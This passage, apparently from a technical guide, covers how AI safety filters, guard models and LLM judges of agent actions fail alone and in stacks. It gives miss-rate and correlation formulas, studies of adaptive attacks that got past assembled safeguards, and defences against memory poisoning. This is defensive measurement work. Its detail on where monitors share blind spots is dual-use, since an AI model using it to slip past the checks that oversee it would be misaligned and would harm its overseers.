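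A search that finds no misses can be strong evidence in a classifier's favor, but only if it would have found some in a worse classifier. Kaur compares an attack that works on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones with a fixed set of prompts that elicit harm 0.1% of the time from unsafe systems and half as often from safe ones. A single failure of the attack divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. The fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a harmful response, to lower the odds as much. If an attack works equally often on safe and unsafe systems, its failure is not evidence either way.

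### Simulation

Engineers use simulation when real tests would be dangerous, slow or expensive, such as when a car might hit a wall. They can sample the braking deceleration from the range measured on real cars, add realistic error to the distance sensor's readings, and run thousands of approaches overnight, most of them at speeds inside the band. *CORE-RL* takes its 45 runs from a simulated robot whose controller must keep to a speed limit.

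When tests run in simulation, the bound on the failure rate applies to the simulated machine. It applies to the real machine only as far as the simulator is accurate, and the simulator has its own validity region. A tyre model fitted to dry and fully wet asphalt may be least accurate on a damp road, where evidence for the two controllers is also lacking. Before relying on simulated results there, engineers need to compare the simulator's predictions with at least a few real runs in the same conditions. A language model that plays a user is also a simulator, and it might mix the two domains in messages that no real user would send.

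### How guard models do outside their test distribution

The rise from 2% to 20% in the coding assistant example is invented, but researchers have measured drops in performance of this size in guard models, which are language models or classifiers trained to screen prompts and answers.

Fomin tested the same kind of classifier in two ways. In the standard test, training and test samples came from the same datasets. In the other, he trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out. He measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For a classifier that reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the standard test to 0.912 in the other. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. The losses were more uneven than these averages show. On one left-out dataset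 of attacks against AI agents, the classifier caught 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. The standard test would not have predicted the second result, since that classifier's AUC there was 0.998.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten publicly available guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The new prompts put harmful requests into professional settings such as research or company business. Accuracy on five of the models was:

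| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on public prompts and had the largest drop, 57.2 points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped only 6.5 points, but it caught just half of the harmful prompts overall. In about 11% of cases, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

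Some of these losses come from the different mix of prompts in the two sets. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, against 93% of the new ones, and a guard that lets nearly everything through scores badly when few prompts are harmless. Young's totals imply that LlamaGuard-3-8B caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 91% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones, so the mix doesn't explain its loss. Young wrote the new prompts himself and expected them to be hard. There were 145 of them, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points. He also can't tell whether the guards had seen the public prompts in training or had just learned their style. Either way, a company that chose the guard with the highest public score would have picked the one whose score fell most on the new prompts.

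### When the policy changes

An unchanged input can cross a boundary if the policy changes. The developers of A and B already disagreed about a user who claims to be an administrator. Two studies of image guards measured the effects of such differences.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, edited 62 unsafe images to remove only the offending part of each. They then labelled the pairs under five policies, from one that allows everything to one that forbids even an embrace. Their main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe images a guard catches with the share of flagged images that are unsafe, and is 100 for a perfect guard. The most permissive policy counts every image as safe, so a model given standard fine-tuning on it learned to answer "safe" and scored 100% on that policy and 0 on the other four. Fine-tuning on the second-strictest policy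 is a fairer test, and it raised the model's score on that policy from 70.9 to 73.7 but lowered its score on the strictest one from 70.3 to 58.4.

QwenGuard-7B, an existing guard, scored 84.6 on the benchmark its own developers built, 43.6 on another and 32.8 on the edited pairs. An ordinary vision model with no safety training of this kind scored 48.7 on the edited pairs.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept the image fixed and changed only the policy text. Its benchmark has 2,000 cases built from 265 images, and nearly every image is allowed under one policy and forbidden under another. A guard that blocks everything gets half of such cases right, so the paper adds a stricter score that counts a pair only if the guard classifies the image correctly under both policies. GuardReasoner-VL-3B had an F1 of 59.2 but a paired score of only 3.2 out of 100, and one of Piao and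 colleagues' models had an F1 of 51.0 and a paired score of 4.0. These guards' answers depended mostly on the image and little on the policy.

### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving some samples more weight and removing the features that identify a dataset. The best gained 0.7 points and the worst lost 1.75. Some features that identify the dataset also help detect attacks, so removing them can make detection worse.

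Training on matched pairs has worked better. Song and colleagues trained their guard, PolicyShiftGuard, on the same image under a policy that forbids it and one that permits it, and penalized the guard unless its "unsafe" score was clearly higher under the forbidding policy. The paired score of the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 4.8 to 72.1. When it was trained on the same extra data without the penalty, its average F1 was 17.7 points lower, so the gain came from the comparison and not just from more examples. However, the guard's F1 was 86.8 on policies from the families it had trained on and only 67.0 on policies from new families. Piao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on edited pairs, but their model scored less than a point higher than the untrained model on their own benchmark.

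Format is another boundary. A harmful request may appear in a chat message or in the log of an agent's actions, and a guard built for one format can fail on the other. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report in *UNIGUARD* that PolicyGuard-4B scores an F1 of 87.6 on the policy violations it was built to detect, but 7.1 on a benchmark of agent logs. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, answers, conversations and logs, and trained a small guard to treat versions of the same case alike. Its F1 rose by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, with almost no loss on ordinary prompts and answers. The gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy also shrank by 35 points, which matters if a system sends only uncertain cases to a human.

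Much of that gain reflects a low starting point, since the original guard scored below 10 on two of the three benchmarks. The new scores range from 65 to 75, and the guard is still more than 20 points behind the specialist on policy violations. Pham and colleagues trained the guard on synthetic data and make no claim about new kinds of harm.

A company that can't retrain a guard can try to predict the guard's mistakes. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains separate models to predict whether a guard's verdict is right. On datasets held out from training, two of the three methods it compares do better than always accepting the guard's verdict in 11 cases out of 13, though the benefit shrinks as the guard gets more accurate.

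For the coding assistant, the company could split the 400 mixed messages at the start, send one half to both developers as training data, and keep the other half for testing. This would be less work than collecting a new test set later. If the developers trained on all 400, their classifiers would probably do well on those messages, and the company would need a fresh set, from different sources, to find out whether the classifiers had improved on mixed messages in general.

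## Calculating the error rate of combined filters

The company wants at most 8% of harmful mixed messages to get past both classifiers, and so far it knows only that A misses 20% of them and B misses 25%. If both classifiers receive every mixed message unaltered and either can block it, a harmful message gets through only when both miss it. The share of harmful mixed messages that both miss is the joint miss rate, J.

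### What two miss rates say on their own

Call the two miss rates p₁ and p₂. Every message that both classifiers miss is one that A misses and one that B misses, so J can't be larger than the smaller rate. For a lower limit, count the messages that at least one classifier misses. Adding p₁ and p₂ counts the shared misses twice, so the share is p₁ + p₂ − J. It can't exceed 1, which gives

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

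For the mixed messages, this means that both filters miss between 0 and 80 of the 400, or 0 to 20%. The lower limit is above zero only for very poor filters. For example, if one filter misses 70% of messages and the other misses 60%, at least 30% must get past both.

### Adding the error correlation

Give each message a score of 1 if A misses it and 0 if A catches it, and do the same for B. A's average score is p₁ and its variance is p₁(1 − p₁). The product of the two scores is 1 only when both classifiers miss, so its average is J, and the covariance of the scores is J − p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation, φ, which is 0 when the errors are independent. Rearranged,

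J = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For the mixed messages, J = 0.05 + 0.173φ. Nobody has measured φ for A and B, but Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a median φ of 0.43 between pairs of language models that judged the same actions by AI agents. The last column below includes the 140 misses on chat and 78 on commands that the company already expects.

| Errors of A and B | φ | Missed by both, of 400 | Joint miss rate | All misses per 10,000 harmful inputs |
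|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same message | −0.29 | 0 | 0% | 218 |
| Independent | 0 | 20 | 5% | 238 |
| Correlated like Yang's judges | 0.43 | 50 | 12.4% | 268 |
| Shared as far as possible | 0.87 | 80 | 20% | 298 |

With its limit of 250 misses per 10,000, the company can accept a φ of at most about 0.17.

The table stops at 0.87 because φ can reach 1 only if the two classifiers miss exactly the same messages. B misses 100 and A misses 80, so A must catch at least 20 of B's misses. Putting J = p₁ into the formula, where p₁ is the smaller rate, gives the maximum:

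φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

The maximum φ falls as the two miss rates move apart. For filters that miss 1% and 25%, it is 0.17. At that value the weaker filter catches nothing that the stronger one misses, even though a φ of 0.17 looks harmless. Yang therefore reports φ as a fraction of its maximum.

If the company has both verdicts on each of the 400 messages, it can count the shared misses and doesn't need φ. The formula is useful when the company has to use a correlation from a similar pair of filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the formula applies to two safeguards judging the same input in parallel. It doesn't apply if A rewrites the message before B reads it. It also doesn't apply if testers write separate attacks against each classifier and then compare which harmful topics got through, because the two classifiers never saw the same messages.

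With three filters, even knowing each filter's miss rate and all the pairwise correlations isn't enough to calculate how often all three miss the same case. If each filter misses half of the cases and every pair is independent, all three can miss together on anywhere from none of the cases to a quarter of them.

### False alarms

A second filter that can block messages on its own also adds its false alarms. If filter A stops a share f₁ of harmless messages, filter B stops a share f₂, and both stop a share K of them, the pair stops f₁ + f₂ − K. This combined rate is at least the larger of the two filters' rates and at most their sum.

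Suppose A stops 3% of harmless mixed messages and B stops 4%. Together they stop between 4% and 7%. The figure is 6.9% if their false alarms are independent and 5.4% if the correlation between them is 0.43. Correlation therefore lowers the combined false alarm rate, whereas it raises the combined miss rate. The company has to measure the correlation between false alarms separately from the one between misses, using harmless messages. Adding filters also increases false alarms. Ten independent filters that each stop 1% of harmless messages together stop 9.6%.

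These percentages apply to very different numbers of messages. If there are 1,000 harmless mixed messages for every harmful one, and the correlation is 0.43 for both kinds of error, adding B to A blocks 30 more of the 400 harmful messages and nearly 10,000 more of the 400,000 harmless ones. If the system instead blocked a message only when both classifiers flagged it, a harmful message would get through whenever either classifier missed it, and a harmless one would be blocked only when both wrongly flagged it.

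### Why independently built components fail together

Two developers may share no data, staff or methods and still build classifiers with correlated errors, because some messages are harder to classify than others. Suppose 320 of the 400 mixed messages have the command on its own line, the other 80 have it inside a paragraph, and A's and B's errors are independent within each kind.

| Mixed messages | Number | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
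|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command on its own line | 320 | 32 (10%) | 40 (12.5%) | 4 |
| Command buried in prose | 80 | 48 (60%) | 60 (75%) | 36 |
| All | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 (25%) | 40 (10%) |

The joint miss rate is 10%, twice what the overall rates would give if the filters' misses were independent, and φ is 0.29. Buried commands make up a fifth of the messages but three-fifths of A's misses. A message that A misses is therefore more likely than average to contain a buried command, which B is also more likely to miss.

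Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the general result for computer programs. They imagined the population of all programs that teams might write to one specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Two programs drawn at random from that population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that arise in use, this is

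E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the prediction under independence. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected under independence.

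The gap can be far larger when failures are rare and concentrated in a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure and the average program fails on 0.58% of all inputs. If programs failed independently, two of them would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs. In the model, they fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times as many.

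Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, so that each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. The extra term is then the covariance of the two functions, which can be negative. If B missed 30% of the commands on their own line and only 5% of the buried ones, it would still miss 25% overall, but only 3% of the commands would get past both classifiers.

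So it helps to choose methods that tend to fail on different messages. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and they warn that a more diverse component may also perform worse. For example, replacing B with a filter that missed 60% of mixed messages, but whose errors were independent of A's, would give a joint miss rate of 12%, hardly better than keeping B at a φ of 0.43.

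These models describe averages over many possible programs. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, as Eckhardt and Lee note, or on exactly the same ones. The models explain why the company should expect a positive φ, but it still has to measure φ for A and B.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence came from N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from the same specification and a voter takes the majority output. Its supporters expected separately written programs to fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student got 15 worked examples, and each program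 then had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set of tests so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so teaching at one university doesn't explain them.

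One of those faults shows why φ should be reported with its maximum possible value. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, some programs tested for an angle of 0 degrees but not 180 degrees. This made one program fail 231 times and another fail on 37 of those same 231 occasions. For that fault alone, φ is only 0.40, but that is the highest value those two failure rates allow.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result, arguing that the student programmers had followed no proper development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small for diverse solutions. Their own experiment at UCLA, with six programs, had found just one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*,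 answered that the student programmers had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs' average failure rate was 0.07%, far lower than the 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment. They also pointed out that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently. They found no test of independence in the published UCLA results.

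The evidence favors Knight and Leveson on the narrow question of independence. The results of a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, which one of the critics, John Kelly, helped run, were also inconsistent with independence. The critics could still be right that a stricter process reduces shared failures, but showing this would require a controlled comparison. They also objected that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the failed programs produce similar wrong outputs. That doesn't help with filters, because every filter that misses a message produces the same output, which is to let the message through.

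Knight and Leveson limited the conclusion of their experiment to the one problem they had studied and did not say that redundancy was useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that, in the same data, majority votes of three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Before screening, the programs covered 23 models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages for which they could calculate φ, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same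 mistake of drawing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for one program to 131 for three.

Dependence between filters is much easier to detect than to rule out. If two filters each miss one harmful input in 1,000, independence predicts one joint miss in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint rate is no higher would take about three million harmful test inputs without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

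### The beta factor

Engineers have long had the same problem with hardware. Two pumps may wear out at different times, or one flood may stop both. The beta factor, β, which Yang calls the standard treatment of common-cause failure, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables the others. For two similar components that each fail with probability p, a simple version of the model is

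J = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers failures from a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. With p = 0.1% and β = 5%, the pair fails with probability 0.0051%, about 50 times the 0.0001% it would be if their failures were independent.

Because of the first term, J is never less than βp, so adding a second component can't reduce failures by more than a factor of 1/β, which is 20 in this case. When two filters have the same low miss rate, φ limits the benefit in nearly the same way as β. For example, if two filters each miss 1% and φ is 0.43, they jointly miss 0.44%, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. The second filter therefore removes only a little over half of the first filter's misses.

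The model fits a flood that disables two pumps at once better than it fits hard messages. A buried command only makes each classifier more likely to miss, and how often buried commands occur depends on the traffic. In the example with two kinds of mixed message, B also misses half of the messages that A misses. If buried commands rose from 20% to 40% of mixed messages, that share would rise to about 63%, even though neither classifier had changed. A β taken from one set of test cases may therefore be wrong for another, and one taken from pumps is even more likely to be wrong.

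### Why boundary cases raise the correlation

Knight and Leveson suspected before their experiment that people working separately tend to make the same mistakes, for example in handling boundary conditions. There are more specific reasons to expect shared mistakes from classifiers. Mixed messages are rare in both developers' data, so neither classifier was trained on many of them. The policy may also be least clear for these messages, and Ron and colleagues traced many shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

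Even a small band can have a large effect on the total. Suppose the company runs both classifiers on all traffic and finds that, outside the band, A misses 2% of harmful inputs and B misses 3%. Out of 10,000 harmful inputs, A then misses 272 and B misses 388, and multiplying the two overall rates predicts about 11 joint misses. Calculating each region separately gives about 6 joint misses outside the band and 20 inside it, or 26 in all, even though the errors are independent within each region. If φ inside the band is 0.43, the total is about 56, and about nine-tenths of those joint misses fall in the band, which holds 4% of the harmful inputs.

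Littlewood and colleagues derive this split for any division of the inputs into separate classes. The joint failure rate is the product of the overall rates, plus one covariance for differences between classes and another for dependence within them. They expect dependence within classes to be positive in most cases, so they suggest that regulators treat the class-by-class result as the lowest joint failure rate a developer may claim. Here, the company shouldn't claim fewer than 26 joint misses per 10,000 without direct evidence, and the true number may well be higher.

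Boundary cases don't raise the correlation if they are hard for only one component. If B still missed only 3% of mixed messages, there would be about 8 joint misses per 10,000 harmful inputs, as independence predicts. B's miss rate can stay this low when the inputs in A's boundary band are well inside B's validity region. If B did better inside the band than outside it, the band would lower the correlation.

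Two components may also be weak near the same boundary and still fail on different cases. Four of Knight and Leveson's programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers only in borderline cases because of rounding. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but more than one of them failed on the same input only eight times.

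## What measurements of stacked AI safeguards have found

The company knows how often A and B each miss mixed messages, but not how often both miss the same message. Three studies published between August and October 2026 measured stacks of AI safeguards. Their results suggest what the company should expect, and their problems can help it measure this properly.

### Rules and model judges on the same actions

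Yang compared five components that decide whether to let an AI agent's action through, using 1,119 actions an agent might take, such as running a shell command. One component is a set of hand-written rules that look for patterns in the text. The other four are language models prompted to judge each action, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Of the actions, 560 are labelled as ones to block and 379 as ones to allow. The other 180 are labelled "warn" and don't count towards any error rate.

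| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (Claude Haiku, Claude Opus) | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and Claude Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rule layer alone misses more harmful actions than Haiku does, but pairing it with Opus cuts the number that get past both from 29 to 7.

Misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of judges, but in none of the four pairs of a judge and the rule layer. Using judges from different companies made little difference to the correlation. When Yang later ran a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections of actions, its misses were about as correlated with the other judges' misses as theirs were with each other. Some of this correlation arises because certain actions are hard for any judge. Yang estimates this share at 32% to 62%, depending on the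 method.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang expresses the benefit of stacking as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, n. Let g be the geometric mean of the components' miss rates, which for two components is √(p₁p₂). Then n is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would have the joint miss rate J actually measured:

J = gⁿ, so n = ln J / ln g.

For the two judges, g is 0.105 and J is 0.052, so n = ln J / ln g = −2.96 / −2.25 ≈ 1.32. The second judge therefore adds about a third of an independent layer. For the rule layer and Opus, g is 0.119 and J is 0.0125, so n = −4.38 / −2.13 ≈ 2.06. This is slightly above 2 because there were slightly fewer joint misses than independence predicts, but with only 7 joint misses, the 95% interval runs from 1.72 to 2.48.

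Any two judges together were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and all four were equivalent to fewer than two. The rule layer combined with any one judge was equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.1 layers.

The measure is lowest when the other component also misses everything the better one misses, so J equals the smaller miss rate. This floor is 1 when the two miss rates are equal and approaches 2 as they move apart. Yang also tested a second set of rules that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Paired with the judges, these rules scored between 1.91 and 1.97. Those scores are weak evidence of near-independence because the floor for these pairs was already between 1.83 and 1.88.

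For the coding assistant's mixed messages, g is √(0.20 × 0.25) ≈ 0.224, and the limit of 8% corresponds to ln 0.08 / ln 0.224 ≈ 1.69 layers. If A and B behaved like two of Yang's judges, between 10% and 16% of harmful mixed messages would get past both, and the company would exceed its limit. If they behaved like the rule layer and a judge, the company would probably stay within the limit. These estimates are rough because Yang's components judged different material and had lower miss rates.

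Other studies report an "effective number" of judges, which is easy to confuse with n. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average φ of 0.39 among nine judges, which gives an effective number of 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to 1.41 independent judges.

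The effective number measures how precisely a panel's votes estimate an average, and it doesn't depend on how rare the errors are. Two filters with a φ of 0.43 have an effective number of 1.4 at any miss rate, but their n falls from about 1.32 when each misses 10.5% of harmful cases to 1.12 when each misses 0.1%. The effective number therefore overstates how much a second layer helps when safeguards rarely fail.

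### Better components that add nothing

Yang added a pack of rules about cloud services to the rule layer. The new rules cut that layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the judges already caught every additional action it stopped, so the same number of actions got past the full stack. A team that tested only the rule layer would have reported a clear improvement.

On one collection, the pack lowered n for the rule layer and Haiku from 2.03 layers to 1.81, although the same two harmful actions got past both layers before and after. This happened because the rule layer's own miss rate fell while the joint miss rate did not. So n is useful for comparing how much two components' weaknesses overlap, but only J gives the proportion of harmful actions that get through.

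All four judges missed 19 of the 560 harmful actions, counting requests for human review as misses, and the original rules caught all but 2 of those. But how much the rule layer helped depended heavily on the kind of action. It missed about 6% of harmful actions in two of the collections and 52.9% (46 of 87) in the third, which covers cloud services, identity systems and automated software builds. The default rules don't cover those subjects, so this collection lies largely outside the layer's validity region. Even if its errors were fully independent of its partner's, a layer with that miss rate would let through about half of the harmful actions its partner missed.

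The components' errors were also less independent on unfamiliar code. Yang ran the rule layer and three judges on 558 risky code snippets from another research team. The rule layer missed 77% of them, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. Pairs that included the rule layer were now only about halfway between their floor and full independence. Errors had been close to uncorrelated where the components worked well, so a company that measured φ there and applied it to the boundary band would underestimate the joint miss rate.

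Rules do not always complement models, either. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a study of systems made of several AI agents, tested fixed checks on message routing, format and permissions. Alone, these checks lowered the success rate of attacks only from 27.1% to 26.4%. Checks on the meaning of messages, added to an existing guard, lowered it from 7.8% to 5.1%. Hossain and colleagues also found a trade-off between independence and accuracy. Their most independent panel mixed strong models with weaker ones, and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

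### Scoring requests for human review

A safeguard can also send an action to a person for review instead of blocking or allowing it. The OpenAI judge in Yang's study marked 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. If those count as caught, the judge missed 8 (1.4%) and was the most accurate, but otherwise it missed 55 (9.8%) and was about average.

This choice changed five of Yang's conclusions. It changed the judge's own rank and how correlated its misses seemed to be with those of the others. With review scored as a miss, the apparent advantage of mixing vendors halved, and the number of actions the judge caught that the three Anthropic judges had missed fell from 21 to 13. On one collection, the advantage of rule-and-judge pairs over pairs of judges became significant in all 12 comparisons, up from 6.

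Yang's stack had no human reviewers, so the study can't show which score is right. A company with reviewers can measure the share r of harmful escalated actions that they stop. The OpenAI judge would then miss 8 + 47 × (1 − r) actions. With r = 80%, that is about 17, or 3.1%. The company has to measure r on escalated cases, which are probably harder than average, and with reviewers who have a realistic workload. Until it has done so, it should report both scores.

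### Which model gave the verdicts

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but the service used Claude Opus 4.8 to complete 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only trace of the change was a field that recorded which model answered each call. Yang had planned to keep only the verdicts from the majority version, but that would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so the main results include both versions.

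The older Opus model judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud collection and 32% of those in another, so differences in Opus's results between the two collections may partly reflect the change of model. Results can differ greatly between versions. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions and raised 4 false alarms on the 379 harmless ones, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a later run, missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms.

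The pattern of shared errors varied much less than the miss rates. When Yang repeated the study with fixed versions, pairs of judges were still equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and pairs that included the rule layer to 1.9 to 2.2. Both ranges count review as a miss.

### Why no detected correlation is not independence

The correlation between the rule layer's misses and the judges' was close to zero, but Yang does not call them independent. Before collecting the final verdicts, Yang set a criterion based on the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action when the rule layer misses it, divided by the odds when the rule layer catches it. If the misses are independent, the ratio is 1. To pass, the 90% confidence interval for the rule layer and a judge had to lie between 0.5 and 2.

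After Yang corrected for testing four pairs, no pair passed under both ways of scoring review. Three of the four would have failed even with a measured ratio of exactly 1, because they had too few misses. With review scored as a catch, the interval for the rule layer and the OpenAI judge ran from 0.31 to 10, because only two actions got past both. All four pairs passed a looser criterion, a φ below 0.30, but so did a pair of judges with an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang had said in advance that such a result would disqualify the criterion.

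A safety argument should therefore use the interval for the joint miss rate. For the rule layer and Opus, the upper end of that interval is about 2.6%, nearly twice the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Yang combined verdicts that each component gave separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed also assembled their safeguards and attacked the result. They placed seven safeguards around two small open models and used automated attacks that adapt to the safeguards, trying to get answers to 100 harmful requests. One of the seven, a guard model, stopped nearly everything in the main test, so they also studied the other six without it. On the more easily attacked model, Vicuna-7B, they found:

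| Question | Test | Result without the guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Are two safeguards weak on the same harmful requests? | Attack each one separately and compare which requests succeed | φ between 0.49 and 0.65 |
| Do two safeguards miss the same prompts? | Give both the same prompts | φ between about 0.4 and 1.00 |
| How often does an attack on the whole stack succeed? | Attack the assembled stack | 57% |

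Much of the correlation in the first set arises because some requests are easier to get the model to answer, so it is weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than it appears. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times against the model with no safeguards, and the successes in those runs had a correlation of 0.62 with each other. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.03 above that. Controlling for how often each request succeeded with no safeguards reduced the average correlation by 71%, and the estimate of difficulty's share from a fitted model was 83%. On the second model, Llama-2, the same control removed only 34%, so the company can't use these percentages to correct its own measurements.

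The φ in the second row is 1.00 because two of the safeguards blocked none of the 800 shared prompts, so each returned the same output as the unprotected model. A correlation alone can't distinguish safeguards that work but miss the same prompts from safeguards that do nothing.

A company needs to know how often attacks get through the assembled stack, and the separate tests underestimated this rate. When the six safeguards were attacked one at a time, 47% of the requests got past all six, but attacks on the assembled stack succeeded on 57%. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so stacking reduced the rate by 8 percentage points, less than half of the 18 predicted from the separate tests.

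### False refusals and thresholds that did not transfer

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested all seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts. When each safeguard ran alone, 60 of the prompts were refused at least once. If the safeguards only blocked, the full stack should refuse the same 60. It refused 83, including 23 that had gone through with every safeguard individually. Two of the seven alter the prompt, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, which were chosen to look sensitive.

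Thresholds were another source of false alarms. One safeguard computes a score from the model's internal activations and blocks a prompt when the score passes a threshold. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold to block about 1% of a general collection of harmless prompts, but the safeguard then blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark. A similar safeguard, using an earlier layer, was better at telling two collections of harmless prompts apart (AUC 0.87) than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones (AUC 0.64). It had largely learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from, the same problem Fomin found in classifiers for malicious prompts.

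### A defence that stopped working inside the stack

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) studied four defences against memory poisoning, an attack that plants harmful notes in the memory an AI agent keeps between conversations. Two of the defences use fixed rules to check text and its origin. The third uses a language model to screen each turn of a conversation before the agent stores it. The fourth, a reranker, uses a language model to judge each memory when the agent retrieves it.

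Bhowmik's program combined the defences by wrapping each one around the next. The reranker's code was written to access the memory store directly, but inside the stack it was given another defence instead, so it failed with an error on every question. The program crashed, which made the problem easy to notice, and Bhowmik fixed it before the reported runs. An earlier version of the program had treated failed calls to the language model as verdicts of "trust". If the program had handled this error the same way, the reranker would have approved every memory and appeared to raise no false alarms.

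After the fix, the stack increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) by 4.5%, the sum of 1.5% for the screen and 3.0% for the reranker. Bhowmik found no detectable loss of accuracy, although the study was too small to detect a loss of one or two points. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed the memories that the reranker withheld without good reason. When the reranker ran alone, it withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and in an audit of 50 withheld memories, only 2 had content that justified withholding them. All the conversations were harmless, so these results don't show how well the defences stop attacks, alone or together.

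An earlier version of the study attributed a 4.4-point loss of accuracy to the reranker. Bhowmik later found that the tests with the reranker had used a different language model from the tests without it, and that the change of model accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points.

### A protocol for measuring a stack

1. Before running anything, choose the harmful and harmless cases, assign each to a region, and decide how to score escalations, errors and missing verdicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated grader declined to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader judged 167 of those harmful. Counting them as safe would have made the safeguards look better than they were.

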